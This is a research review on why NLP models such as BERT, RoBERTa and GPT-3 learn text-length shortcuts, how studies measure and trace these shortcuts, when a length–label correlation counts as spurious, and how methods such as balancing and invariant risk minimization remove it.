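When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's contribution was 64 times as large, they relied on it too much even when it was right only 85% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and much weaker in linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs.

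Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified network with two layers. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

$$a \times \mu$$

where *a* is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. For features that are right 80% and 90% of the time, μ is 0.84 and 1.28. Such a network would therefore be more sensitive to length than to meaning in the second case of the table if length were more than about 1.5 times as available. An optimal learner would still let meaning decide.

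The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, so the 1.5 is not an exact figure for a language model. The experiments used artificial numbers and images, not text. In one of them, an image classifier relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Length may be highly available for a similar reason, since every word contributes to it, but this is only an analogy.

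The closest equivalent for language is an experiment in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). They finetuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In each pair, a grammar rule determined the label, and a spurious feature was correlated with that label. In four pairs, the spurious feature was length, with grammatical sentences longer than ungrammatical ones.

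They measured how easily a model could extract each feature by training it to detect that feature alone. The result is in bits, and it is lower the sooner the model detects the feature accurately. They then added counterexamples, which were ungrammatical sentences with the spurious feature, to the main training set and recorded how many the model needed to follow the grammar rule almost perfectly.

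The easier the grammar rule was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In an experiment with number sequences, counterexamples in 0.1% of the training data were enough when the intended rule was whether a sequence contained a 1 and the spurious feature was whether it contained a 2. But the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples when the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal.

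Length was easier for BERT to extract than the competing grammar rule in all four pairs. Extracting it took 28 to 94 bits, compared with 183 to 443 for the rules. If the same holds for entailment, BERT should adopt length unless enough training examples contradict it, and in a fully length-skewed training set none do. But Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends their idea to training that rewards a model's outputs instead of giving it correct labels.

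### How easily can a model extract length?

Jiang and colleagues, whose adversarial test removed length divergence as a cue, also measured how much length information their models contained. They trained a small classifier to sort texts into six length groups from a model's internal representation alone. If the groups were equally common, random guessing would score about 17%. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, before and after each model's training on a dataset. BiMPM and ESIM started with random weights, while BERT was already pretrained.

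| Dataset | BiMPM | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 56.18 → 63.85 | 58.28 → 65.83 | 72.63 → 70.66 |
| Twitter-URL | 54.47 → 64.66 | 56.99 → 65.43 | 72.63 → 72.10 |
| TrecQA | 56.23 → 57.35 | 55.81 → 66.59 | 72.63 → 81.33 |
| Microblog | 57.03 → 57.64 | 56.89 → 66.06 | 72.63 → 75.08 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models learn about text length during training, and that this partly explains their bias. The results for ESIM and BiMPM, two older kinds of network, support the first claim, although BiMPM barely improved on two of the datasets. BERT's results support it only in part, because its score rose on TrecQA (question answering) and Microblog (search) but fell slightly on the two paraphrase datasets, QQP and Twitter-URL.

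The link between information about length and the bias is even weaker. BERT gained the most information about length on TrecQA, but its mean average precision there rose instead of falling on the adversarial test. The probe also measured the length of a single text, while the suspected shortcut depends on the difference in length between two texts.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lets BERT "forget about superficial information". Their figures are evidence against this, because BERT before finetuning scored higher than either of the other networks did after training. More usefully, their results show that a network needs little training to represent length, since even encoders with random weights scored well over 50%. During finetuning, a model therefore only has to learn to connect length to the label.

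Baillargeon and Lamontagne looked for the part of RoBERTa that links length to the label. They divided the model into three parts: the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors; the encoder, whose 12 layers process those vectors; and the output head, which turns the result into a label. They trained each part separately for 10 passes through data in which length predicted the label perfectly.

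| Part trained | Original test | Matching test | Reversed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Output head | 77% | 98% | 51% |

Training the encoder alone was enough to produce a complete length shortcut. Baillargeon and Lamontagne are surprised that the embeddings learned no such shortcut, since they contain information about position. But the model learned hardly anything when only the embeddings were trained, and its scores on all three tests were close to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether embeddings contribute to the shortcut when the whole model is trained.

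The output head's scores are more informative. The head's input came from the pretrained encoder, which didn't change, so both the length and the content of the text must have been available there before finetuning. The head used both, but once the encoder could change, the model used only length. This is a reason to doubt that full finetuning generally weakens a length shortcut by making the meaning easier to use. Baillargeon and Lamontagne ran each test only once and don't name the dataset, although the scores fit the Yelp reviews.

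### Do pretrained models prefer length to grammar?

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found that models mostly didn't prefer length to features of grammar. If availability were all that mattered, the models should have preferred length to most of those features. The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining data they estimated at 30 billion words.

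They finetuned each model on sentences for which two rules gave the same label. One rule was about grammar, such as whether the sentence contained an adjective or whether its main verb ended in "-ing". The other was about a surface feature, such as whether the sentence was longer than a certain number of tokens. They varied the length by attaching subordinate clauses such as "If Sue wakes". They then tested the models on new sentences for which the two rules gave opposite labels.

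| Surface feature competing with grammar | What the models tended to follow |
|---|---|
| Length | Grammar, in most models |
| Title case ("The Cat Chased a Mouse") | Title case, strongly |
| Presence of "the" | The surface feature, less strongly |
| Word order, such as "the" before "a" | The surface feature, less strongly |

The result for length held even when no training example favoured grammar over length. Only one of the 13 models was RoBERTa-base, so "most models" must include some with much less pretraining. Over all the surface features together, though, more pretraining made a difference. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred grammar, and even it often followed the surface feature. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer training examples that contradicted the surface rule to switch to grammar.

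Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature when only that feature predicted the label, and excluded the results of those that couldn't. Nearly all could learn to detect length, so an inability to detect it doesn't explain the result.

This seems to conflict with two other findings. In one, Lovering and colleagues found that BERT could extract length much more easily than grammar, which should have given length the advantage. Their grammar rules may have been harder, since deciding whether a verb agrees with a distant subject takes more work than noticing an adjective.

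The conflict with Baillargeon and Lamontagne is sharper, because their RoBERTa-base ignored the content of reviews completely when length predicted the label. The two-cue calculation suggests this happened because length fitted the training data better than sentiment did. In the grammar experiment, both rules fitted every training sentence. In the altered review data, length fitted every example, but sentiment didn't, since RoBERTa normally gets between 2% and 5% of reviews wrong. The reviews that the model couldn't classify by sentiment would keep pushing it towards length. Reviews also differed in length much more than single sentences did, which may have made length more available.

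Neither experiment is enough to predict which rule a model will choose on HANS or PAWS-X. As in the grammar experiment, both rules fit the skewed training data, but on these benchmarks the model has to compare two texts. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer the intended feature in entailment, because entailment depends on grammar, word meaning and world knowledge together.

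### Length and meaning in a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* studies which of two equally predictive features GPT-3 uses, and one of its tests compares length with entailment. The prompt had 16 MNLI examples whose labels matched both the entailment relation and whether the hypothesis was shorter or longer than the premise. In the 1,200 test examples, the two features always predicted different labels. The researchers ran the same kind of test on other tasks, and tested both the base GPT-3 and a version trained further to follow instructions.

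| Length competing with | Base GPT-3 followed length | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 followed length |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| The answer to a yes/no question | 62.2% | 25.4% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Whether a review is positive | 1.6% | 1.4% |

On entailment, the instruction-tuned model clearly preferred the intended task. The base model leaned towards surface features overall, mainly because it favoured word overlap and genre. It was nearly tied between the intended task and length, with a score of 52.3%. Random answers would score 50%, so the model may have had no preference, or it may not have learned either rule.

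Another result suggests that the relative length of two sentences was hard for GPT-3 to use. When the researchers instructed the tuned model to say whether the hypothesis was shorter than the premise, it followed length on only 34.1% of the test examples. Adding an explanation based on length to every example raised this to 53.8%. The base model stayed near 50% with either change. Schoch and Ji's prompts differed in total input length, which may be easier to detect, and their length gaps were much larger.

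*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* suggests that the tuned model may perform better because it was trained on similar tasks. But the two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not be the only reason. Both models are old, and the study gives no direct evidence about models from late 2026.

GPT-3 followed sentiment on more than 98% of the conflicting reviews, while finetuned RoBERTa followed length on all of them. A prompt with 16 examples may mostly help a model recognise a familiar task, such as judging reviews. Finetuning on thousands of examples pushes the model much harder towards any feature that fits the few it still gets wrong. The models also differ in size and pretraining, so prompting versus finetuning may not fully explain the result.

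More pretraining doesn't always make a model rely less on length. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, but RoBERTa-large and Electra-base were exceptions when the feature was answer length. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical reason why learning to fill in missing words makes a model more robust, but it deals with misleading individual words, and length isn't tied to any particular word.

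### Where in the network do shortcuts arise?

Two studies from 2025 traced other shortcuts through a network in more detail than the three-part test of RoBERTa. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) studied the overlap rules that HANS targets. They finetuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers, on increasing amounts of MNLI, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recover the correct answers from the model's internal representations.

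| MNLI examples in finetuning | Probe's accuracy on MNLI | Probe's accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |

These figures are from layer 23. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux treat the gap between MNLI and HANS as a measure of the shortcut. By this measure, BERT acquired the shortcut after somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 finetuning examples and didn't have it beforehand. The gap was largest in the last five layers.

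They also conclude that models rely more on the shortcut when finetuned on more examples, but the gap was 15 points with 8,000 examples and 14 with 16,000. They can't fully explain the sudden fall on HANS at 8,000 examples. The threshold of 1,000 examples is unlikely to apply to length-skewed data, since 200 were enough in Schoch and Ji's experiment.

With 16,000 examples, BERT's own answers on HANS were still close to chance, although the probe got 72% right. BERT therefore seems to have kept some information about the correct answer without using it. If so, it followed a shortcut even though the meaning was at least partly available. But the probe was trained on correct answers, so it may have combined information in a way that BERT never did.

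In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied a much simpler cue, actors' names. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then finetuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a name, adding the name from the opposite class to test reviews lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review altered this way.

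To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced the activations of each one with those from a run on a different name. The effect began in the first layer, which retrieved information associated with the name. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, then used it in the last two layers to shift the prediction towards one label. In a test on positive reviews, copying this pathway's activations into a run with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the misleading name's effect.

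These results partly conflict. Eshuijs and colleagues find that the first layer is an essential part of the shortcut, while the BERT study finds the shortcut almost entirely in the last five layers. The difference in methods may explain this. A probe for the correct answer can detect where a shortcut affects the decision, but it may miss an early layer that only identifies the cue. Replacing activations can detect both kinds of layer.

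Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux found no sign of the overlap shortcut in pretrained BERT, while Jiang and colleagues could easily read length from the pretrained model. These findings are compatible if pretraining supplies the information and finetuning connects it to a label.

The pathway for actor names may not work for length. A name is in one place, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that the attention heads could favour a label before the model had finished processing the review. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can detect a long text before the end but a short one only at the end. Among studies of networks' internal workings, only the three-part test of RoBERTa traced a length shortcut through to the model's answers, and it treated all 12 encoder layers as one block.

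## When is a correlation between length and label spurious?

A correlation between length and label is clearly spurious when it exists only because of which examples someone chose, as in the skewed training sets for HANS and PAWS-X. It is harder to judge in entailment data that people wrote. Longer hypotheses usually make more claims, which makes them less likely to follow from the premise, so part of the correlation may come from the task itself.

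Researchers also define "spurious" differently. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a third factor instead of one variable affecting the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious if it failed on new data, and in 104, if it had nothing to do with the task. Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. This matters for length because the cue in SNLI holds in its own test set but reverses in SEA-NLI.

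### Two clear cases

Schoch and Ji distinguish between length that carries information about the task and length that is an artifact of data collection. They give identifying a text's author and detecting deception as examples of tasks where length is informative. Some authors favour long sentences, so sentence length is evidence of who wrote a text, and a model should use it.

The correlation between length and label is spurious in training sets that experimenters have skewed by length. They can reverse it by swapping which label gets the short pairs and which gets the long ones, without changing what counts as entailment. A model therefore can't learn anything about entailment from this correlation.

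### Should any single feature predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature.

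The argument applies quite well to length, since an entailed hypothesis can be long and a neutral one short. But Gardner and colleagues mostly analyse words, and they admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

They test for violations by comparing a label's share among the examples with a feature, $\hat{p}$, with the share $p_0$ expected if the feature carried no information:

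$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples with the feature. Suppose the feature is having a hypothesis of at least 12 tokens, and a third of the whole dataset is neutral. These are invented counts for that length bin:

| Hypotheses in the bin | Neutral | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 900 | 360 | 40% | 4.2 |
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 40% | 13.4 |
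| 90,000 | 30,600 | 34% | 4.2 |

Testing many features will produce some high scores by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Six length bins and three labels would require 18 tests, and at the 1% overall significance level that Gardner and colleagues use, *z* would have to exceed about 3.3. A bin in which 40% of the hypotheses are labeled neutral would pass this threshold if it held 900 hypotheses, but not if it held 90.

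A share of 34% also passes the test if the bin is large enough, although always answering "neutral" there would be right only 34% of the time instead of 33%. The test measures our confidence that a cue exists, not how much a model could gain by using it. In the Quora question pairs, for example, non-paraphrases in the quarter with the greatest length divergence give a *z* of about 28, but knowing a pair's quarter doesn't improve the best guess of its label.

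Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such a cue. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards a fraction *r* of the examples that combine a feature with one of two labels. The other label's share among examples with the feature is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If a writer discards half of the long "true" pairs, two thirds of the remaining long pairs are "false", no matter how many pairs the writer produces.

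Eisenstein objects that almost no natural dataset could meet the requirement. In a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, negation must appear in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones for neither negation nor the adjective to predict the sentiment. A larger grammar adds more such conditions. Failing the requirement is therefore a good reason to investigate a length cue, but it doesn't prove the cue is an artifact.

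### Would changing the length change the label?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use a causal criterion instead. A model is counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property, and whatever depends on it, never changes the model's prediction:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

For length, *X(z)* is the text as it would have been with length *z*. Invariance is desirable if the correct label would stay the same too, and with length that depends on what the extra words say. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Here are four possible hypotheses:

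| Hypothesis | What the extra words add | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks. | – | entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks and true is true. | Nothing | entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. | Information from the premise | entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | New information | neutral |

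Length affects the label only through the new information that extra words add to a hypothesis, so it can serve as a rough measure of how much the hypothesis claims. Once a model has checked every claim against the premise, the word count doesn't help it predict the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, because replacing it leaves the label unchanged. The word "not" is often necessary in entailment, because removing it can change the label, although it doesn't determine the label alone. Joshi, Pan and He say their analysis also covers text length, but length doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the effect of shortening a text depends on which words are removed. Deleting "and true is true" leaves the label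 unchanged, while deleting the words that give a woman's purpose can turn a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one.

Veitch and colleagues also derive a condition that researchers can check without rewriting any text. When writers start from a label and write text to fit it, an invariant model's predictions should be unrelated to length among examples with the same label. Measuring accuracy for each label in each length bin, as Schoch and Ji do, is one such check. The condition assumes that length is unrelated to other things that affect the prediction, such as difficulty. If long pairs are harder, a model that ignores length will still do worse on them.

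### Added detail makes entailment less likely

A hypothesis follows from its premise only if every detail in it does. Suppose each detail has an 80% chance of following from the premise, a 10% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of contradicting it, independently of the other details. One contradicting detail makes the whole hypothesis contradict the premise.

| Details | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicting |
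|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| 4 | 41% | 25% | 34% |

If longer hypotheses contain more details, they should be entailed less often even when their writers have no habits that tie length to label. *Granuscore* (2026) found that longer sentences were more specific in film reviews, tweets, Yelp reviews and news, but none of these sentences came from entailment data.

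Some words, such as "no", reverse the direction of entailment. "Some dogs bark" entails the more general "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark". It entails the more specific "No puppies bark". It also entails "No dogs with red collars bark", so adding words to a premise can produce a hypothesis that it entails.

Sentences that behave like "Some dogs bark" are called upward monotone, and they seem to be the usual case. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, ran an automatic tagger on 3,113 hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI. The tagger found no word such as "no", "every" or "most" that would affect the direction in 2,558 of them (82%). Choi checked 150 of these hypotheses by hand and judged 138 to be upward monotone. All the hypotheses came from pairs on which only three of five annotators had originally agreed,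 so the share may differ in the full datasets.

If a dataset mixes "some" and "no" sentences in the right proportions, length could be unrelated to the label overall even though adding detail affects the label in both types. Eisenstein shows that the same can happen with negation in reviews. A dataset that passes Gardner and colleagues' test may therefore still contain features that affect the label.

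Added detail can't fully explain the length cues in real datasets, where the way people or models write hypotheses can evidently outweigh its effect. In the calculation above, contradiction becomes more common as details accumulate, and no choice of probabilities would make contradicting hypotheses shorter on average than entailed ones. Yet contradicting hypotheses are the shortest in CMNLI, the largely translated Chinese dataset. Neutral hypotheses are the longest in CMNLI and SNLI, which fits the habit of adding a purpose or modifier. In SEA-NLI, where GPT-5.2 wrote the hypotheses, the entailed ones are the longest.

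Researchers could estimate how much of the correlation between length and label comes from the task itself by studying sentences that nobody wrote to fit a label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. To make a similar comparison for length, researchers could pair sentences from existing documents and then have annotators label the pairs.

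### Three ways a length cue can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three sources of spurious correlations, using causal diagrams based on those of Veitch and colleagues. All three can produce a length cue:

| Source | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | A writer receives a label and writes a sentence to fit it | Long neutral hypotheses in SNLI |
| A common cause | Some third factor affects both length and label | A HANS template that fixes both |
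| Selection | Someone keeps certain combinations of length and label more often | Schoch and Ji's skewed training sets |

Crowd-written hypotheses mostly belong in the first row. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI this way because workers were asked to write text for a given label. The resulting correlation can reflect both workers' habits and the fact that added detail makes a hypothesis less likely to be entailed, so knowing how the text was written doesn't settle whether all of the correlation is spurious.

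When datasets are combined, the collection method can be a common cause of length and label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several ways of collecting hypotheses. A method based on similar sentences produced longer hypotheses than the standard method, and entailment was its least common label. In data pooled from both methods, long hypotheses could be entailed less often even if length and label were unrelated within each method.

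Selection changes which texts the model is given, not the texts themselves. On HANS, Schoch and Ji's selection probably interacted with a common cause, because choosing pairs by length also favoured certain templates. Chance can also produce a cue, as it probably did in WNLI's small validation set.

Knowing what caused the correlation between length and label helps predict when a model that relies on it will fail. If the correlation came from how examples were selected, it largely disappears when the test examples are a random sample of HANS or PAWS-X. If it came from the writers' habits, it remains in test data from the same writers and may reverse when other people write the hypotheses. If length and label share a common cause, such as the collection method, the correlation changes when one method supplies more of the data.

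### What could removing the correlation cost?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset can't remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a model should learn. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels. A model can still memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" does, and balancing the pairs as well would leave it nothing to learn.

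Balancing a dataset on total input length can leave a cue in hypothesis length, in length divergence, or in a combination such as length and genre. Balancing every combination of features would remove the differences that make one hypothesis entailed and another neutral. Deleting examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave that word mostly in neutral and entailed examples.

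Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some of these correlations are useful when the context is incomplete. If someone asks who the US president is without giving a date, it is reasonable to assume they mean the current one. Similarly, when the evidence doesn't settle whether a hypothesis follows, a model might reasonably give a more detailed hypothesis a lower probability of entailment. But this is a weak reason to keep a length cue, because the model has both texts and can compare their details directly. Length is only a rough measure of detail, and the same assumption would cause errors on SEA-NLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

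Requiring invariance can also make predictions worse. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, enthusiastic customers write longer, more detailed reviews, which other customers find more helpful. A model that predicts helpfulness but must be invariant to the writer's enthusiasm would have to ignore that extra detail, even if it were useful in every setting.

Joshi and colleagues found that removing information about word overlap from RoBERTa-large's internal representations sharply lowered its accuracy on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Removing information about "!!", which they had added mostly to neutral examples, made little difference. They didn't try this with length. Removing length information could lower accuracy if it also removed information about how much a hypothesis claims.

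## Can a length shortcut be removed?

A length shortcut can usually be removed if the training data includes some examples where length doesn't predict the label. Researchers can then delete or reweight examples, or change the training objective, so that using length helps the model less. When length predicts every training label, as in the skewed training sets for HANS and PAWS-X, most of these methods can't work because there are no counterexamples, and the best option is to show the model new examples.

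| Method | What it requires | If length predicts every training label |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting examples until length is uninformative | Knowing that length is the cue | No training data remains |
| Rewriting texts to change their length | Knowing that length is the cue | It helps a little |
| Invariant risk minimization | Two training sets in which the cue differs in strength | It works like ordinary training |
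| Reweighting with a bias-only model | A list of suspected cues | The main model learns very little |
| Examples in the prompt | A few examples without the cue | It can still work |

### Deleting examples at lengths with only one label

Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried to remove a length cue they had created by deleting some reviews from a dataset. From the reviews that remained, they deleted those at lengths where only one label occurred, then finetuned RoBERTa-base on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the original test set.

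| Overlap before the repair | Amazon, before | Amazon, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| 50% | 70.3 | 95.2 | 74.6 | 97.8 |
| 25% | 60.0 | 94.7 | 64.5 | 97.5 |
| 0% | 53.2 | – | 56.0 | – |

The repaired models did as well as models trained on the full, unaltered data. They must also have done well on reviews that break the length rule, because about 53% of the Amazon test reviews follow it, and a model that got all of those right would still need about 90% on the rest to reach 95.2% overall. Before the repair, the model with 50% overlap got only 38% of the rule-breaking reviews right.

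At 25% overlap, the repaired Amazon model had trained only on reviews of 70 to 85 tokens, yet it could classify much shorter and longer ones. This result is encouraging, but Amazon has 3.6 million training reviews, so many remained after the deletions. A dataset as small as WNLI would have far fewer examples left.

The method also suits the researchers' cue because they made it with sharp cut-offs. In SNLI, long hypotheses are more often neutral, but entailed and contradicting ones can be long too, so deleting examples whose lengths occur with only one label would remove very little of the cue. In the most skewed HANS prompts, the labels share no lengths, so the same deletion would leave no examples.

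### Making texts longer or shorter

When texts with different labels never have the same length, researchers can rewrite them to create some overlap. Baillargeon and Lamontagne lengthened reviews from the short class by inserting blanks equal to about 15% of the text on average, and shortened reviews from the long class by replacing some pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank. They then used RoBERTa to fill in all the blanks.

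| Overlap on Amazon | Accuracy on Amazon | Overlap on Yelp | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 84% | 87.7 → 90.4 | 80% → 89% | 94.4 → 86.6 |
| 50% → 65% | 70.3 → 77.2 | 50% → 62% | 74.6 → 73.9 |
| 25% → 46% | 60.0 → 69.2 | 25% → 40% | 64.5 → 79.1 |
| 0% → 24% | 53.2 → 62.8 | 0% → 15% | 56.0 → 69.0 |

The gains are smaller and less consistent than those from deletion. The paper describes the method as successful on both datasets at overlaps of 50% and below, but accuracy on Yelp fell slightly at 50%.

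On Amazon, accuracy rose about as much as expected from the increase in overlap. For example, a straight line between the earlier results at 50% and 80% overlap gives 79% accuracy at 65% overlap, close to the 77.2% in the table. The rewriting therefore seems to have weakened the length cue without teaching the model to ignore it. The Yelp results don't fit this pattern, because the largest drop came where overlap rose to 89%. The rewriting may have damaged the reviews. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may also have affected the results.

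Rewriting is riskier for entailment than for reviews. An extra adjective rarely makes a positive review negative, but changing "Dogs bark" to "Dogs bark loudly" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, so someone would have to check the labels again.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also mention weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. It had prevented older recurrent networks from using length, but it didn't remove the shortcut in their own work on insurance claims.

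### Balancing the labels within length groups

Jiang and colleagues retrained their models on data in which length divergence no longer predicted the label. They balanced the Quora question pairs (QQP) by deleting pairs the same way they had for their adversarial test. Balancing works for gradual cues as well as sharp ones, but it requires knowing which kind of length to balance.

| Model | Accuracy on the original QQP test | Accuracy on the adversarial test | Gap between the tests |
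|---|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid | 70.18 → 76.47 | 68.66 → 75.97 | 1.52 → 0.50 |
| BiMPM | 81.52 → 81.44 | 80.91 → 81.06 | 0.61 → 0.38 |
| ESIM | 82.15 → 81.65 | 81.38 → 81.23 | 0.77 → 0.42 |
| BERT | 83.51 → 84.85 | 82.57 → 84.24 | 0.94 → 0.61 |

Jiang and colleagues name ESIM on QQP as the only exception to the improvement. Across all datasets and measures, 11 of the 56 scores fell, but none outside ESIM on QQP fell by more than 0.6 points.

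The shrinking gaps are better evidence of reliance on length than the gains are. The gap shrank for all four models after retraining, and the difficulty of the test pairs alone doesn't easily explain this, because the pairs were the same before and after. Difficulty could explain the original gaps, if the pairs missing from the adversarial test were easy, but reliance on length probably caused part of them. Except for MatchPyramid, though, the changes are only a few tenths of a point, and differences between training runs could be that large.

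Some of the gains on search data were very large. ESIM's mean average precision on Microblog, for example, rose from 14.54 to 37.15. Jiang and colleagues suggest that length differences and label imbalance were more severe in these datasets. The gains may also come from their balancing method, which deleted the quarter of queries with the highest divergence. Their definition assigns a very large divergence to any query that has no relevant documents or no irrelevant ones, so these queries would have been deleted first. Removing them could improve training for reasons unrelated to length.

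### Penalising cues that vary

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can be applied without identifying the cue, but it needs at least two training sets, called environments, in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. It tries to represent the texts so that the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. If length predicts the label better in one environment than in another, the best way to use it differs between them, so the model should learn to ignore it.

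Finding such a representation exactly is too difficult computationally, so Grunenwald and colleagues used a common approximation. It minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, and Φ gives the model's scores for the labels. Those scores are multiplied by *w*, so raising *w* makes the model more confident. *w* stays at 1, but the derivative measures whether a different confidence would lower the loss in that environment. The weight λ determines how much the penalty counts.

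Suppose length indicates the correct label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in a second. A model using only length would do best on the combined data by assigning its answers 80% probability. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so the model incurs a penalty in both. The table compares this model with one that judges meaning correctly 75% of the time in each environment, and with one that guesses.

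| Model | Loss | Penalty with λ = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Meaning only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Guessing | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training would favour length here, because it has the lowest loss. IRM favours meaning.

Grunenwald and colleagues used the same percentages, 70% and 90%, in their experiments with length as the planted cue. For film descriptions, they kept only the shortest and longest quarters of the texts. For news, they linked each of the four topics to a different quarter of the length range.

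| | Ordinary data, ordinary training | Ordinary data, IRM | Reversed-length test, ordinary training | Reversed-length test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
| News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |

IRM lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on ordinary film data and 4.5 points on ordinary news data. Some loss was to be expected, because length still predicted the label in that data and the model had stopped using it. On films, the IRM model was almost equally accurate whether or not length was misleading, so little of the shortcut can have remained. On news, it was still 4.5 points less accurate on the reversed-length test. The model may still have used length a little, or the articles in that test may have been harder.

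When the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training examples, IRM still scored 68.5% on reversed films and 77.9% on reversed news, far higher than ordinary training did.

### When would IRM fail on entailment?

The main difficulty with invariant risk minimization (IRM) is finding suitable training environments. Grunenwald and colleagues built theirs by controlling the strength of the cue, and they found that IRM worked better the more the cue's strength differed between environments. If it doesn't differ, IRM has no advantage over ordinary training. Splitting a fully skewed HANS or PAWS-X training set in two would therefore not help, because length predicts every label in both halves.

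Natural divisions of the data may not help much either. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study that used MNLI's genres as environments for invariant risk minimization (IRM) and found little benefit. IRM did better in that study when the researchers built environments with different amounts of a particular bias, but this requires knowing what the bias is.

They also set λ to 100 after comparing four values by their accuracy on data with the cue reversed. Someone who didn't already suspect length couldn't run this test. On films and news, all four values beat ordinary training, but the choice could still matter. On news with 20% of the labels wrong, λ = 125 scored 61.2% and λ = 100 scored 79.7%.

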